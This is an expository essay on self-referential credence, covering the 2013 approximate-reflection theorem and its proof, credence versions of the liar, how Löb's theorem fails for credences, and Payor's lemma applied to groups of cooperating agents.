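Bowen discusses a similar problem, using a sentence equivalent to "every credence function in your set gives this sentence less than 1/2". If the credences in Alice's set range from 0 to 1, the sentence is false and she should reject it, but if every function gives it a low credence, it is true. Bowen replies that it should be indeterminate which set of credences Alice has. A new sentence can then refer to this indeterminacy, and the answer is another layer of indeterminacy, without end. The liar paradox leads to the same kind of regress, and Bowen does not consider the regress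 a special objection to the proposal. Still, Alice can never completely describe her attitude without creating another problem.

#### Limited introspection

The remaining option is to keep a single coherent credence function and accept that Alice does not fully know what it is. Timothy Williamson has argued on different grounds that people are not always in a position to know their own states of mind. Cieśliński and colleagues note that their results fit this view.

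Alice misjudges her own credence in M whatever value she picks, but some values make the error worse. M is equivalent to "my credence in M is not at least 1/2", so she must give both the same credence. If she gives them 0.3, she is 70% confident that her credence in M is at least 1/2, which is false. If she gives them 0.8, she is 80% confident that her credence in M is below 1/2, which is also false. If she gives them exactly 1/2, she is evenly divided over whether her credence in M is at least 1/2, even though it is.

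Caie could still object that a rational person should know this much about herself. But at 1/2 Alice's ignorance is slight, because her credence lies exactly on the boundary specified in M. His argument allows her to be certain that her credence is strictly between 0.49 and 0.51.

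## A credence function that knows itself to within any margin of error

A coherent reasoner cannot always know its exact credences. But nothing so far rules out Alice being certain that her credence in M is between 0.49 and 0.51, or between 0.4999 and 0.5001. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proved that a coherent reasoner can know its credences in all sentences at once to within any margin of error, including sentences about its own credences.

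Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop at MIRI. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls that the group spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that worked.

### Approximate reflection

As before, P is the reasoner's actual credence function and cr is the symbol for it in the reasoner's own language. Approximate reflection is the requirement that, for every sentence φ of that language and all rational numbers a and b,

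if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < cr(φ) < b) = 1.

A reasoner whose credence in rain is 0.62 must therefore be certain that this credence is between 0.6 and 0.7, and that it is between 0.6199 and 0.6201. It need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.62. The numbers a and b may lie below 0 or above 1, so the requirement also covers credences of 0 and 1.

The implication runs in only one direction. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether this made it empty, since a reasoner could perhaps satisfy it by being certain of every sentence of the form a < cr(φ) < b, whether true or not. A coherent reasoner cannot do this, because it cannot be certain both that its credence in rain is below 0.3 and that it is above 0.6.

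The requirement also has a consequence in the other direction:

if P(a ≤ cr(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose that P(φ) is below a. Then by approximate reflection the reasoner is certain that cr(φ) < a, so it gives credence 0 to a ≤ cr(φ) ≤ b. The same happens if P(φ) is above b. So if the reasoner gives even a one-in-a-million credence to "my credence in rain is at least 0.6 and at most 0.7", then its credence in rain is in that range. Another commenter found this the strangest part of the theory. But a reasoner that knows its credences to within every margin gives credence 0 to any range of values that misses the true one by some margin.

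The first principle uses strict inequalities and the second allows equality. Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, explains the difference by imagining that the reasoner reads its credences off an instrument that it can make as precise as it likes, but never infinitely precise. If a credence is above 0.3, a precise enough reading will show that it is. If it is exactly 0.3, no reading can rule out that it is slightly more or slightly less. One of the paper's authors thought this a modest limitation, since he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers when he writes programs either.

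### A liar at 0.3

Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The diagonal lemma provides a formal version, W, for which the theory proves

W ↔ cr(W) < 0.3.

What credence can a reasoner with approximate reflection give to W?

- Suppose P(W) is below 0.3, say 0.2. Since 0.1 < 0.2 < 0.3, the reasoner is certain that cr(W) is between 0.1 and 0.3. It is then certain of W, so its credence in W is 1 and not 0.2.
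- Suppose P(W) is above 0.3, say 0.4. The reasoner is certain that cr(W) is between 0.3 and 0.5, which refutes W. Its credence in W is therefore 0 and not 0.4.
- Suppose P(W) is exactly 0.3. Any interval that strictly contains 0.3 also contains numbers on both sides of it, so none of the reasoner's certainties about cr(W) settles whether cr(W) is below 0.3. The reasoner can be unsure, and a credence of 0.3 in "cr(W) < 0.3" is exactly what it needs.

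At 0.3, its beliefs about W look like this:

| Statement | Credence |
|---|---|
| cr(W) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001 | 1 |
| cr(W) is below 0.2999 | 0 |
| cr(W) is below 0.3 (equivalent to W) | 0.3 |
| cr(W) is 0.3 or more | 0.7 |

In Yudkowsky's description, the reasoner thinks there is about a 30% chance that P(W) is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over. Approximate reflection does not determine how the 0.7 divides between "exactly 0.3" and "over 0.3". Seen from outside, P(W) is not below 0.3, so the reasoner is right to lean against W, which claims that it is. If the reasoner became certain that P(W) is not below 0.3, its credence in W would fall to 0, and W would be true.

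A commenter wondered whether closed intervals, which include their endpoints, would make the implication hold in both directions. The authors replied that they had tried closed intervals without success. Closed intervals fail for W. If P(W) is 0.3, it lies in both the closed interval from 0.2 to 0.3 and the one from 0.3 to 0.4. The reasoner would have to be certain that cr(W) lies in both, so it would be certain that cr(W) is exactly 0.3, and W would be refuted.

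The uncertainty at 0.3 comes from "infinite" numbers, which exist in some of the structures the theory allows. A coherent reasoner spreads its credence over complete extensions of its theory, and the extensions that contain W have a total weight of 0.3. Except for a set of zero weight, these extensions also contain "cr(W) < 0.3", "cr(W) > 0.29", "cr(W) > 0.299", "cr(W) > 0.2999" and so on. No ordinary number satisfies all of these, so the extensions describe structures with additional, infinite numbers, like the structures in which some number codes a proof of Gödel's sentence G. In such a structure, cr(W) can fall short of 0.3 by one divided by an infinite number, which is less than every ordinary positive fraction.

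This also means that the reasoner violates countable additivity. It gives credence 0.3 to "for some n, cr(W) is more than 1/n below 0.3", but credence 0 to "cr(W) is more than 1/n below 0.3" for each particular n, and credence 0 to any finite disjunction of these claims.

### Why such a function exists

The argument about W shows only that one sentence has one acceptable credence. Proving the theorem requires finding acceptable credences for all sentences at once, and many of these sentences refer to each other. The proof does this by treating a credence function as a point in a space with one dimension for each sentence, where the coordinate for φ is the credence in φ.

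Let T be a consistent base theory that does not mention cr. Let A be the set of all coherent functions, on the language with cr added, that are certain of everything T proves. This set has three properties:

- It is not empty. T has a complete consistent extension in the larger language, and the function that gives credence 1 to the sentences in this extension and 0 to all others belongs to A.
- It is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. If one function gives φ credence 0.2 and the other gives it 0.6, an equal mixture gives it 0.4. Each function spreads weight over complete extensions of T, and a mixture of two such spreads is another.
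- It is compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of functions in A has a subsequence that converges to a function in A. To find one, choose a subsequence in which the credences in the first sentence converge. Within it, choose another in which the credences in the second sentence converge too, and so on. Taking the first function from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on gives a sequence in which all credences converge. Each law of coherence relates only a few sentences, so it still holds in the limit.

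Suppose P and Q are the credences of two different people. Let R(P) be the list of all sentences of the form a < cr(φ) < b that are true when cr is read as P, and let f(P) be the set of all functions Q in A that assign credence 1 to every sentence on this list. If Q is in f(P), the second person knows the first person's credences to within any margin. To prove the theorem, we need a function P that belongs to f(P), since such a P describes someone who knows her own credences to within any margin.

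Three more facts about f are needed.

First, f(P) is never empty. If T contradicted R(P), it would contradict finitely many sentences on the list. These require only that the credences in finitely many sentences lie in certain intervals. Since cr does not occur in T, we can interpret cr by choosing a number in each interval, so there is no contradiction. T and R(P) together therefore have a complete consistent extension, which provides a member of f(P).

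Second, f(P) is convex, because a mixture of two people who are certain of the same sentences is certain of them too.

Third, f has a closed graph. That is, if P₁, P₂, … converges to P, Q₁, Q₂, … converges to Q, and each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), then Q belongs to f(P). Let a < cr(φ) < b be any sentence in R(P). P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so Pₙ(φ) does too for all large enough n. For those n, Qₙ assigns the sentence credence 1, so Q does too. This step needs open intervals. If P(φ) were allowed to equal b, the values Pₙ(φ) could approach b from above without ever entering the interval, and every Qₙ might assign the sentence credence 0.

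Kakutani's fixed-point theorem completes the proof. Suppose a map sends each point of a non-empty, compact, convex set to a non-empty, convex subset of that set. If the map has a closed graph, then some point belongs to its own image. Applied to f, the theorem gives a P in f(P), and this P is a coherent function with approximate reflection. Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces, as one commenter pointed out, so the proof needs a later extension by Irving Glicksberg or Ky Fan.

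The liar W makes it possible to picture the theorem in one dimension. Ignore all other sentences and ask what credences in W the map returns:

| First person's credence in W | Second person's possible credences in W |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.3 | 0 |

If the first person's credence is 0.2, the second is certain that cr(W) is below 0.3, and so is certain of W. If the first person's credence is exactly 0.3, the second knows only that cr(W) is very close to 0.3 and may have any credence in W. On a graph, the map runs at height 1, drops vertically at 0.3 and continues at height 0. The diagonal, where both people have the same credence, crosses the vertical part at 0.3.

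Exact self-knowledge would remove the vertical part. Someone who knew that the first person's credence was exactly 0.3 would be certain that W is false, so the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal. A commenter was reminded of wiring the output of an electronic NOT gate back into its input. He had suspected it would flip between 0 and 1, but it settled at a voltage in between.

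A map can also have several fixed points. If we reverse the inequality, so that a sentence K is equivalent to "cr(K) > 0.3", the map sends values below 0.3 to 0 and values above 0.3 to 1, and 0, 0.3 and 1 are all fixed points. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one acceptable credence function exists, but it does not determine which one to adopt when there are several.

Reflective oracles use the same freedom at a boundary. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes them as devices that a randomised program can query to check whether the probability of some output, perhaps its own, is above a given rational number. When the probability exactly equals that number, the oracle may answer at random.

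### Is Tarski's theorem about precision?

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. In a passage that the *Walkthrough* quotes, the paper itself concludes that Tarski's theorem is partly "an artifact of the infinite precision" that complete certainty requires.

A credence liar defeats exact self-knowledge in much the same way as the ordinary liar defeats a truth predicate, and allowing an error smaller than any positive fraction is enough to remove the contradiction. The paper objects that theories that leave the liar without a truth value also leave many other sentences undefined, and contain no predicate that tests whether a sentence is undefined. In the paper's own system, every sentence has a credence; for example, W gets 0.3 and "W or not-W" gets 1.

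Work on degrees of truth supports this diagnosis up to a point. *Infinitesimally False*, a post on LessWrong, describes a logic where sentences can have any truth value from 0 to 1. It shows that the liar gets the value 1/2 and that a fixed-point theorem gives consistent values for any finite collection of sentences. But the method works only for properties that vary continuously with the truth value. "This sentence has truth value exactly 0" is still paradoxical, because being exactly 0 is not such a property. W also contains an abrupt threshold, but a reasoner with credences can handle it by being unsure which side of the threshold it is on.

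Imprecision alone is not enough, however. A reasoner that gives every sentence credence 0 or 1 sorts sentences into two classes, as a truth predicate would. Approximate reflection rules this reasoner out, because a credence of 0 in W leads to a credence of 1, and a credence of 1 leads to a credence of 0. Consistency therefore requires giving up both exact self-knowledge and the demand that every sentence be either accepted or rejected outright.

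cr also doesn't behave like a truth predicate for sentences that the reasoner is unsure about. Tarski asked for a predicate that provably applies to φ exactly when φ holds. Suppose we use "cr(φ) > 0.9" as that predicate, and φ has credence 0.5. The reasoner is certain that cr(φ) is not above 0.9, so it takes the claim that φ holds exactly when cr(φ) > 0.9 to be true only if φ is false, and gives it credence 0.5.

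If credences must match the truth, allowing a margin of error no longer avoids Tarski's limit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider functions that give credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No formula of arithmetic defines such a function, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. A formula that gave the credences only to within 1/4 would still separate the true sentences from the false ones, so it cannot exist either. Mercier and colleagues also show that any coherent, countably additive function on the sentences of arithmetic must assign these same credences.

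So the 2013 theorem does not change Tarski's theorem about truth. It shows that a reasoner can know its own credences to within an infinitesimal error. Those credences may still be badly wrong, since the theorem applies even to an unsound base theory such as PA + ¬G.

### Objections to the theorem

The first draft mistakenly made the theorem trivial by stating approximate reflection only for sentences of the original language, which does not include cr. A commenter noticed that this is easy to satisfy, even with credences of only 0 and 1, because one can choose any coherent credences for the old sentences and then add certainty about cr to match. Sentences such as W cause no trouble because they contain cr, so the requirement does not apply to them. The authors replied that the statement was missing the prime mark that distinguished the larger language from the original. Their proof already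 covered the larger language, and they corrected the draft.

A second gap concerns axiom schemas such as PA's induction. The base theory's language does not include cr, so the schema applies only to properties that can be expressed without it. Suppose the reasoner accepts that its credence in the first sentence on an infinite list is at least 0.5, and that its credence in each later sentence is at least as high as in the one before. It should be able to conclude that all these credences are at least 0.5. But that conclusion requires induction on a property that involves cr, and the theory has no induction axiom for such properties.

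The commenter who raised this problem discussed it for set theory and proposed letting the base theory mention cr as long as the theory is consistent with R(P) for every coherent P. This repair changes only the step of the proof showing that f(P) is not empty. PA with induction for the larger language meets the condition, because the ordinary numbers satisfy induction for every property, including any defined from P. A coauthor agreed that the repair looked right. The repair does not allow arbitrary axioms about cr, since some would contradict R(P) for most functions P.

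A similar extension lets the reasoner be certain that its own credences are coherent. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* states this result without proof. The impossibility in its title applies to coherence combined with the inner reflection principle.

The commenter who found the mistake in the first draft also raised the deeper objection that the theorem describes P only from outside. Unlike the provability predicate, cr is a new symbol with no fixed meaning, and the paper does not show that any formula of the language defines the function cr is supposed to stand for. Approximate reflection also describes the reasoner from outside, since it is stated by someone who can refer to P directly. The reasoner is certain of each sentence in R(P), but this is not the same as being certain that it satisfies approximate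 reflection.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later removed part of this objection by constructing a function that is defined by a formula and satisfies approximate reflection when that formula replaces cr. The base theory might prove something about such a formula that contradicts the reasoner's certainties, so the construction keeps the base theory from proving much about the function. The post credits the result to Sam Eisenstat and the post's author, and describes the method as "technical and not fundamental".

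The last objection is that the existence proof gives no way to compute the credences. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he announced the result, and said the theory would need a computable version before it could apply to a self-modifying agent. A commenter asked whether the reasoner could be computable if it settled for less than complete certainty. One reply was that no program can even give every theorem of PA a value above 1/2 and every sentence that PA refutes a value below 1/2.

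No program can output a fraction above 1/2 for every sentence PA proves and below 1/2 for every sentence PA refutes. Suppose a program h did, and let D be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "h(D) is at most 1/2". PA can verify the program's computation. If the output is at most 1/2, PA proves that and hence D, so the output should have been above 1/2. If the output is above 1/2, PA refutes D, so the output should have been below 1/2. The liar sentence W causes no such contradiction because PA cannot calculate cr(W).

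Mercier and colleagues derive the same limit differently. Given a coherent function, a program could go through all sentences in order and add each one or its negation, always keeping the credence in the conjunction of its choices positive. The result would be a complete consistent extension of PA. If the program could compute the credences, it could also list this extension, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

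The best remaining option is a function that is computable in the limit. For each sentence, a program produces an endless series of estimates that converges to the right credence, but it never indicates how close the current estimate is. One such function comes from taking the sentences in order and adding each to PA unless it contradicts what is already there, in which case its negation is added instead. A program cannot always determine that no contradiction will turn up, but it can add the sentence provisionally and revise its choices if it finds one. The choice for each sentence changes only finitely many times. This yields credences of 0 and 1, and a weighted average of several such functions gives values in between.

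The self-reflective function is also computable in the limit, so approximate reflection requires no stronger kind of computation than coherence already does. But Mercier and colleagues consider a limit-computable function as useless to finite beings as one that arithmetic cannot define. Statisticians also use methods that are right only in the limit, but they usually know how quickly the error shrinks as data come in, and here there is no such guarantee. Even if the program's estimate for a sentence stayed at 0.9 for a century, we could not be sure it was near the final value.

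## What approximate self-knowledge gains and what it cannot do

When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he presented it as a new approach to the Löbian obstacle, but nobody had yet worked out whether it removes the obstacle. Löb's theorem does fail when credence replaces proof. But the reasoner has some false certainties about itself, and it cannot believe the principle that describes its own self-knowledge.

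### Löb's proof with credences

A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would start with a threshold, say 0.9. It would state that if the reasoner proves "if cr(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ", then it proves φ. To attempt a proof, we need counterparts of the three derivability conditions:

1. If the reasoner proves φ, then for every number below 1 it proves that cr(φ) is above that number.
2. The reasoner proves that if its credence in φ → ψ is at least 1 − a and its credence in φ is at least 1 − b, then its credence in ψ is at least 1 − a − b.
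3. The reasoner proves that if cr(φ) is at least r, then it is almost certain that cr(φ) is at least r − ε. Here ε can be any positive number, but not 0.

The margin ε is there because the reasoner knows its credences only approximately. Now suppose the reasoner proves "if cr(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if cr(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ", and the reasoner can argue as follows:

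1. Suppose cr(L) ≥ 0.96.
2. Then I am almost certain that cr(L) ≥ 0.95, by condition 3 with a margin of 0.01.
3. L and "cr(L) ≥ 0.95" together imply φ. I have a credence of at least 0.96 in the first and almost 1 in the second, so by condition 2 my credence in φ is above 0.9.
4. By the assumption, φ.

This proves "if cr(L) ≥ 0.96, then φ". But L is the same statement with 0.95 in place of 0.96. If the two numbers matched, the reasoner would have proved L, condition 1 would make it almost certain of L, and φ would follow as in Löb's proof. A smaller margin lowers 0.96 to 0.951 or 0.95001, but never to 0.95, so the proof stops here. The margin enters at step 2, which corresponds to line 5 of Löb's proof, □S → □□S.

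No proof can close the gap, because the probabilistic theorem is false. Let φ be 0 = 1. The reasoner proves that 0 ≠ 1, so it proves that its credence in 0 ≠ 1 is above 0.95. If it also knows that its credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that cr(0 = 1) is below 0.05. That refutes "cr(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9", and a false statement implies anything, so the reasoner proves "if cr(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1". If the probabilistic theorem were true, the reasoner would then prove 0 = 1, which it has already refuted. The same argument works for any threshold above 0.

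The counterexample also shows that no consistent reasoner can satisfy the three conditions without a margin if it knows that its credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1. With ε = 0, the attempted proof would succeed and the reasoner would prove 0 = 1.

A consistent theory cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, but this reasoner can prove that it does not have a credence of 0.9 in 0 = 1. This is a limited gain in self-trust, because the reasoner can know that its credences are coherent without knowing that its theory is consistent. It can still give PA's consistency a credence of only 0.9.

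### Strict and non-strict inequalities

In *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, Maurmann tried to prove a similar theorem for the 2013 system itself, but failed, and explains the failure in terms of open and closed conditions. A condition on credences is open if its inequalities are strict, as in cr(φ) > 0.9, and closed if they allow equality, as in cr(φ) ≥ 0.9. With approximate reflection, if the reasoner's credence in a sentence meets an open condition, the reasoner is certain that it does. If the reasoner gives nonzero credence to a closed condition of this kind, the condition is true.

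The second fact resembles □□φ → □φ, which a sound theory proves only when φ has a proof. If Löb's theorem held generally for credences, an agent with this kind of trust would be certain of everything. Maurmann had checked the existence proof for the 2013 system and found it correct, so Löb's argument had to fail at some step.

To see where, let L now be equivalent to "if my credence in L is above 0, then I am certain that Santa Claus exists". Suppose that the reasoner's credence in L is above 0:

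1. "My credence in L is above 0" is an open condition, so the reasoner is certain of it.
2. Together with L, it implies "I am certain that Santa Claus exists". The reasoner therefore gives some credence to being certain of this.
3. Being certain is a closed condition (a credence of at least 1), so the reasoner really is certain that Santa Claus exists.

We have shown that if the reasoner's credence in L is above 0, then it is certain that Santa Claus exists. This is what L states, so L is true, but the reasoner need not recognize this. L is equivalent to the closed condition "my credence in L is 0, or I am certain that Santa Claus exists", and approximate reflection makes the reasoner certain only of open conditions. A reasoner that is not certain that Santa Claus exists must give L a credence of 0, so it is certain that L is false even though L is true.

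Using different inequalities doesn't help. Step 1 requires the condition on cr(L) to be open. But for the reasoner to recognise L at the end, L as a whole would have to be open, which requires the condition to be closed because it is in the "if" part of L. We can replace one kind of condition with the other by changing the threshold slightly, since a credence of at least 0.95 is also above 0.9499, but Löb's argument fails if the threshold changes at all. Provability has no distinction between open and closed conditions, because a theory proves □S → □□S for every S.

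### A certain falsehood

The credence liar λ, "I am not certain of this sentence", ruled out exact self-knowledge. A reasoner with approximate reflection can give λ a credence, but that credence must be 1. If P(λ) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain that cr(λ) < 1, because this is an open condition. That condition is equivalent to λ, so the reasoner would also be certain of λ, which is a contradiction. Therefore P(λ) = 1. But λ is true only if this credence is below 1, so the reasoner is certain of a false sentence about its own certainty.

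Since P(λ) is above 1 − 1/n for every n, approximate reflection also makes the reasoner certain of each of these inequalities:

| Statement | Credence | True of the reasoner? |
|---|---|---|
| cr(λ) > 0.999 | 1 | Yes |
| cr(λ) > 1 − 1/n, for any given n | 1 | Yes |
| cr(λ) < 1 (equivalent to λ) | 1 | No |
| For some n, cr(λ) ≤ 1 − 1/n | 1 | No |
| cr(λ) = 1 | 0 | Yes |

The reasoner is certain that some number n satisfies cr(λ) ≤ 1 − 1/n, but for each particular n, it is certain that the inequality fails. Countable additivity would require its credence in the first claim to be 0, but that credence is 1, so the discrepancy is as large as possible. The sentence W, the liar at 0.3, also violated countable additivity, but only with a credence of 0.3.

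The weighting of complete extensions behind P is itself countably additive, as a commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* pointed out. As with W, the failure comes from extensions that describe structures with infinite numbers. For P, these extensions have all the weight, and in them cr(λ) is infinitesimally less than 1, so the extension that correctly describes the ordinary numbers and the reasoner's credences has no weight.

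No single extension has any weight, as another commenter argued. The argument, slightly simplified, starts with any sentence G with a credence above 0 and a rational number p close to half that credence. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G′ equivalent to "G, and my credence in G′ is below p". If P(G′) were below p, the reasoner would be certain that it is, so G′ would get the full credence of G, which is above p. If P(G′) were above p, the reasoner would be certain that G′ is false. So P(G′) = p, and G′ divides the extensions that contain G into two groups of roughly equal weight. Repeating this division shrinks the weight of any particular extension toward zero. A reasoner with approximate reflection can therefore never be certain of a complete description of the world.

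Unlike PA, a coherent reasoner with approximate reflection is not sound, because it is always certain of λ, which is false. Christiano did not think this was a serious problem, since the reasoner is wrong only about whether its credence in λ is exactly 1 or very slightly less. The numerical error is tiny, but the reasoner would still accept a bet on λ at any odds and lose.

These errors need not affect arithmetic. The existence proof requires only a consistent base that does not mention cr, so the base could be the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, although no computer could list that set. Everything the reasoner was certain of about numbers would then be true, and it could be wrong only about sentences that involve its credences.

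### The principle it cannot believe

The commenter who first worked out the credence in λ was worried that the problem might be worse. We have just proved that P(λ) = 1. If the reasoner could follow our proof, it would be certain that cr(λ) = 1 and would therefore reject λ, of which it is certain. Christiano replied that we can prove this but the reasoner cannot. It would need the general principle

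for every sentence φ and all rational a and b, if a < cr(φ) < b, then cr(a < cr(φ) < b) = 1.

This is approximate reflection written in the reasoner's own language. It is true when we read cr as P, but the reasoner does not believe it. Suppose it were certain of the principle and of its own coherence:

1. It is certain that if cr(λ) < 1, then it is certain that cr(λ) < 1.
2. Coherence gives λ the same credence as "cr(λ) < 1", so the reasoner is certain that if cr(λ) < 1, then cr(λ) = 1.
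3. A credence cannot be both below 1 and equal to 1, so the reasoner is certain that cr(λ) = 1. This refutes λ, so P(λ) = 0.
4. But we have already shown that P(λ) = 1.

A little less certainty doesn't help, because the principle and coherence together imply not-λ. Since not-λ has credence 0, their conjunction does too. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* came out of a project that needed this credence to be positive. A reasoner with even a small credence in its own reflection principle could have conditioned on the principle, perhaps repeatedly, to gain more power to reason about itself, but it can't do this when the credence is 0.

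The post also states, without proof, that some coherent functions are certain of their own coherence and of a reflection principle of this kind. But these functions do not have approximate reflection. So satisfying the principle and believing it do not imply each other.

For any one sentence φ, the reasoner can believe a version with a margin: "if a < cr(φ) < b, then I am at least 1 − ε sure that a − ε < cr(φ) < b + ε". If the reasoner gives any credence to the "if" part, then P(φ) is at least a and at most b. By approximate reflection, it is then certain that cr(φ) lies in the wider interval and that it is at least 1 − ε sure of this. Otherwise, it is certain that the "if" part is false, and therefore certain of the implication.

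A single statement covering all sentences is harder. One commenter on the post thought that Christiano had proved this impossible for small ε, but the person who replied only sketched an argument and asked for someone to check it. According to the *Walkthrough*, it is not known whether any weaker principle that still captures what is interesting about reflection can be both true of the reasoner and believed by it.

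### Truth-tellers and self-confirming choices

Maurmann wanted a probabilistic Löb's theorem because of sentences like K, "my credence in K is above 0.3". Approximate reflection allows K to have a credence of 0, 0.3 or 1. Löb's theorem settles Henkin's sentence, the counterpart of K in arithmetic, but no such theorem settles K. Assigning an extreme credence to a truth-teller such as K makes that credence correct, whereas assigning one to a liar makes it wrong. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* suggests that some truth-tellers could be true, others false, and others somewhere in the middle.

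Choices can confirm themselves in the same way. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described an agent that chooses between two options, A and B. Let R be equivalent to "my credence in R is below 0.1", so the agent's credence in R is 0.1. Option A pays $10 if R is false and nothing if R is true, so it has an expected value of $9. Option B always pays $5. Now suppose the agent is certain it will choose B, but its credence in R is above 1/2 on the supposition that it chooses A. It then values A at less than $5 and chooses B, as it was certain it would.

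Approximate reflection does not rule this out, because it does not limit what the agent believes when it supposes something to which it gives credence 0. Another commenter explained why a stronger requirement is hard to impose. If the agent's beliefs about itself also had to be accurate when it supposes that it chooses A, then A would have to look best to it under that supposition. A does not look best even then, so the agent could not coherently imagine choosing it.

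### Payor's lemma

The failure of Löb's theorem for credences also has a cost. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, and agents that act on credences cannot use that argument. They may be able to use a related result instead. Payor's lemma states that if a theory proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then it proves φ. The proof is shorter than Löb's:

1. φ → (□φ → φ). This is a tautology, since whatever is true follows from anything.
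2. □φ → □(□φ → φ), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
3. □(□φ → φ) → φ. This is the assumption.
4. □φ → φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□φ → φ), from line 4 by condition 1.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch explains the lemma as a fact about groups. Let φ be "everyone in the group cooperates", and read □φ as "the group verifies that everyone cooperates". Then □φ → φ means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that everyone cooperates, everyone does. This can fail, since verifiers can have bugs and groups can misunderstand themselves. The lemma's assumption is that everyone cooperates if the group verifies that it is trustworthy, and its conclusion is that everyone cooperates.

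For provability in a theory such as PA, Payor's lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post from November 2025, Abram Demski calls □φ "belief" and □(□φ → φ) "trust". Löb's theorem, written as an axiom, means that trust implies belief, and line 2 of Payor's proof shows that belief implies trust. Belief and trust are therefore equivalent for provability, so the assumption of Payor's lemma is equivalent to that of Löb's theorem.

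The lemma is interesting because its proof assumes less, as the table shows. In the last column, "my credence is above 0.9" replaces "the theory proves".

| Ingredient | Löb's proof | Payor's proof | With credences above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | Needed | Needed | Holds |
| Condition 2 | Needed in full | Needed only for implications already proved | Fails in full, but holds for implications already proved |
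| Condition 3 | Needed | Not needed | Holds only with a margin |
| A self-referential sentence | Needed | Not needed | Available |

Condition 2 fails in its unrestricted form because the uncertainty in its two premises can add up. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.92 in φ and 0.92 in "if φ, then ψ". Its credence in ψ may be only 0.84, below the 0.9 threshold. But if it has proved "if φ, then ψ", then φ cannot be more probable than ψ, so a credence above 0.9 in φ guarantees a credence above 0.9 in ψ. Payor's proof uses condition 2 only once, at line 2, and there the implication is a tautology.

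### The lemma with credences

Demski proved a version for credences in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023). Let c be a fixed number between 0 and 1, and let Bφ abbreviate cr(φ) > c. He makes two assumptions about the system:

- if it proves φ, then it proves cr(φ) = 1;
- if it proves φ → ψ, then it proves cr(φ) ≤ cr(ψ).

It follows that if the system proves B(Bφ → φ) → φ, then it proves φ. The proof is Payor's with B in place of □. The result depends on the two assumptions, which Demski said he had not shown to be reasonable. They are consistent, but only trivially, since a reasoner that gives every sentence credence 1 satisfies both. He suggested two more axioms to exclude that reasoner: refuted sentences get credence 0, and cr(φ) + cr(ψ) = cr(φ and ψ) + cr(φ or ψ). He did not know whether all four could hold together, because a system that reasons about its own credences can be inconsistent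 in ways that are hard to see.

All four can hold together because they follow from the typefree axioms of Cieśliński and colleagues, who had shown a year earlier that their system is consistent. So the lemma for credences is a theorem of at least one consistent system that excludes the trivial reasoner. When last edited, in May 2026, the LessWrong wiki's entry *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic version only as something that might work out. However, the consistency proof of Cieśliński and colleagues uses an interpretation in which every credence is 0, 1/2 or 1. A reasoner limited to these credences cannot have approximate reflection, which would require a credence of 0.3 in W.

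Kumar (2023) claimed in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the 2013 functions satisfy Demski's assumptions, which would combine the lemma with approximate self-knowledge. His argument treats "the theory proves φ" and "φ has credence 1" as interchangeable. Demski objected that they are not the same and gave λ as a counterexample, since it has credence 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note that the post's framing was "somewhat confused", though he stood by some of its intuitions.

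Much of the claim survives if we replace "proves" with "is certain of" throughout Payor's proof:

- Lines 1, 3, 4 and 6 need only coherence, since a coherent reasoner is certain of whatever follows from its certainties.
- Line 5 follows from approximate reflection, because a credence of 1 is strictly above c.
- Line 2 needs the reasoner to be certain that its credence in φ is no higher than its credence in Bφ → φ. Approximate reflection does not guarantee this if both credences are exactly c, a case that Kumar's argument overlooks. But the reasoner can infer it if it is certain of its own coherence.

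If such a reasoner is certain of B(Bφ → φ) → φ, it is certain of φ. This conclusion depends on a result that nobody seems to have written up, namely that a function with approximate reflection can be certain of its own coherence.

Certainty is weaker than proof here, since the reasoner is also certain of λ, which is false only because its credence lies exactly at the threshold it mentions. This does no harm in Kumar's main application, a group in which each member cooperates if the credence in "if we probably all cooperate, then we do" is above a personal threshold. "Probably" means with credence above the highest of these thresholds. If the members share a credence function of the kind just described, they are certain that they all cooperate. Their credence in the conditional is then 1, so they do all cooperate, provided every threshold is below 1.

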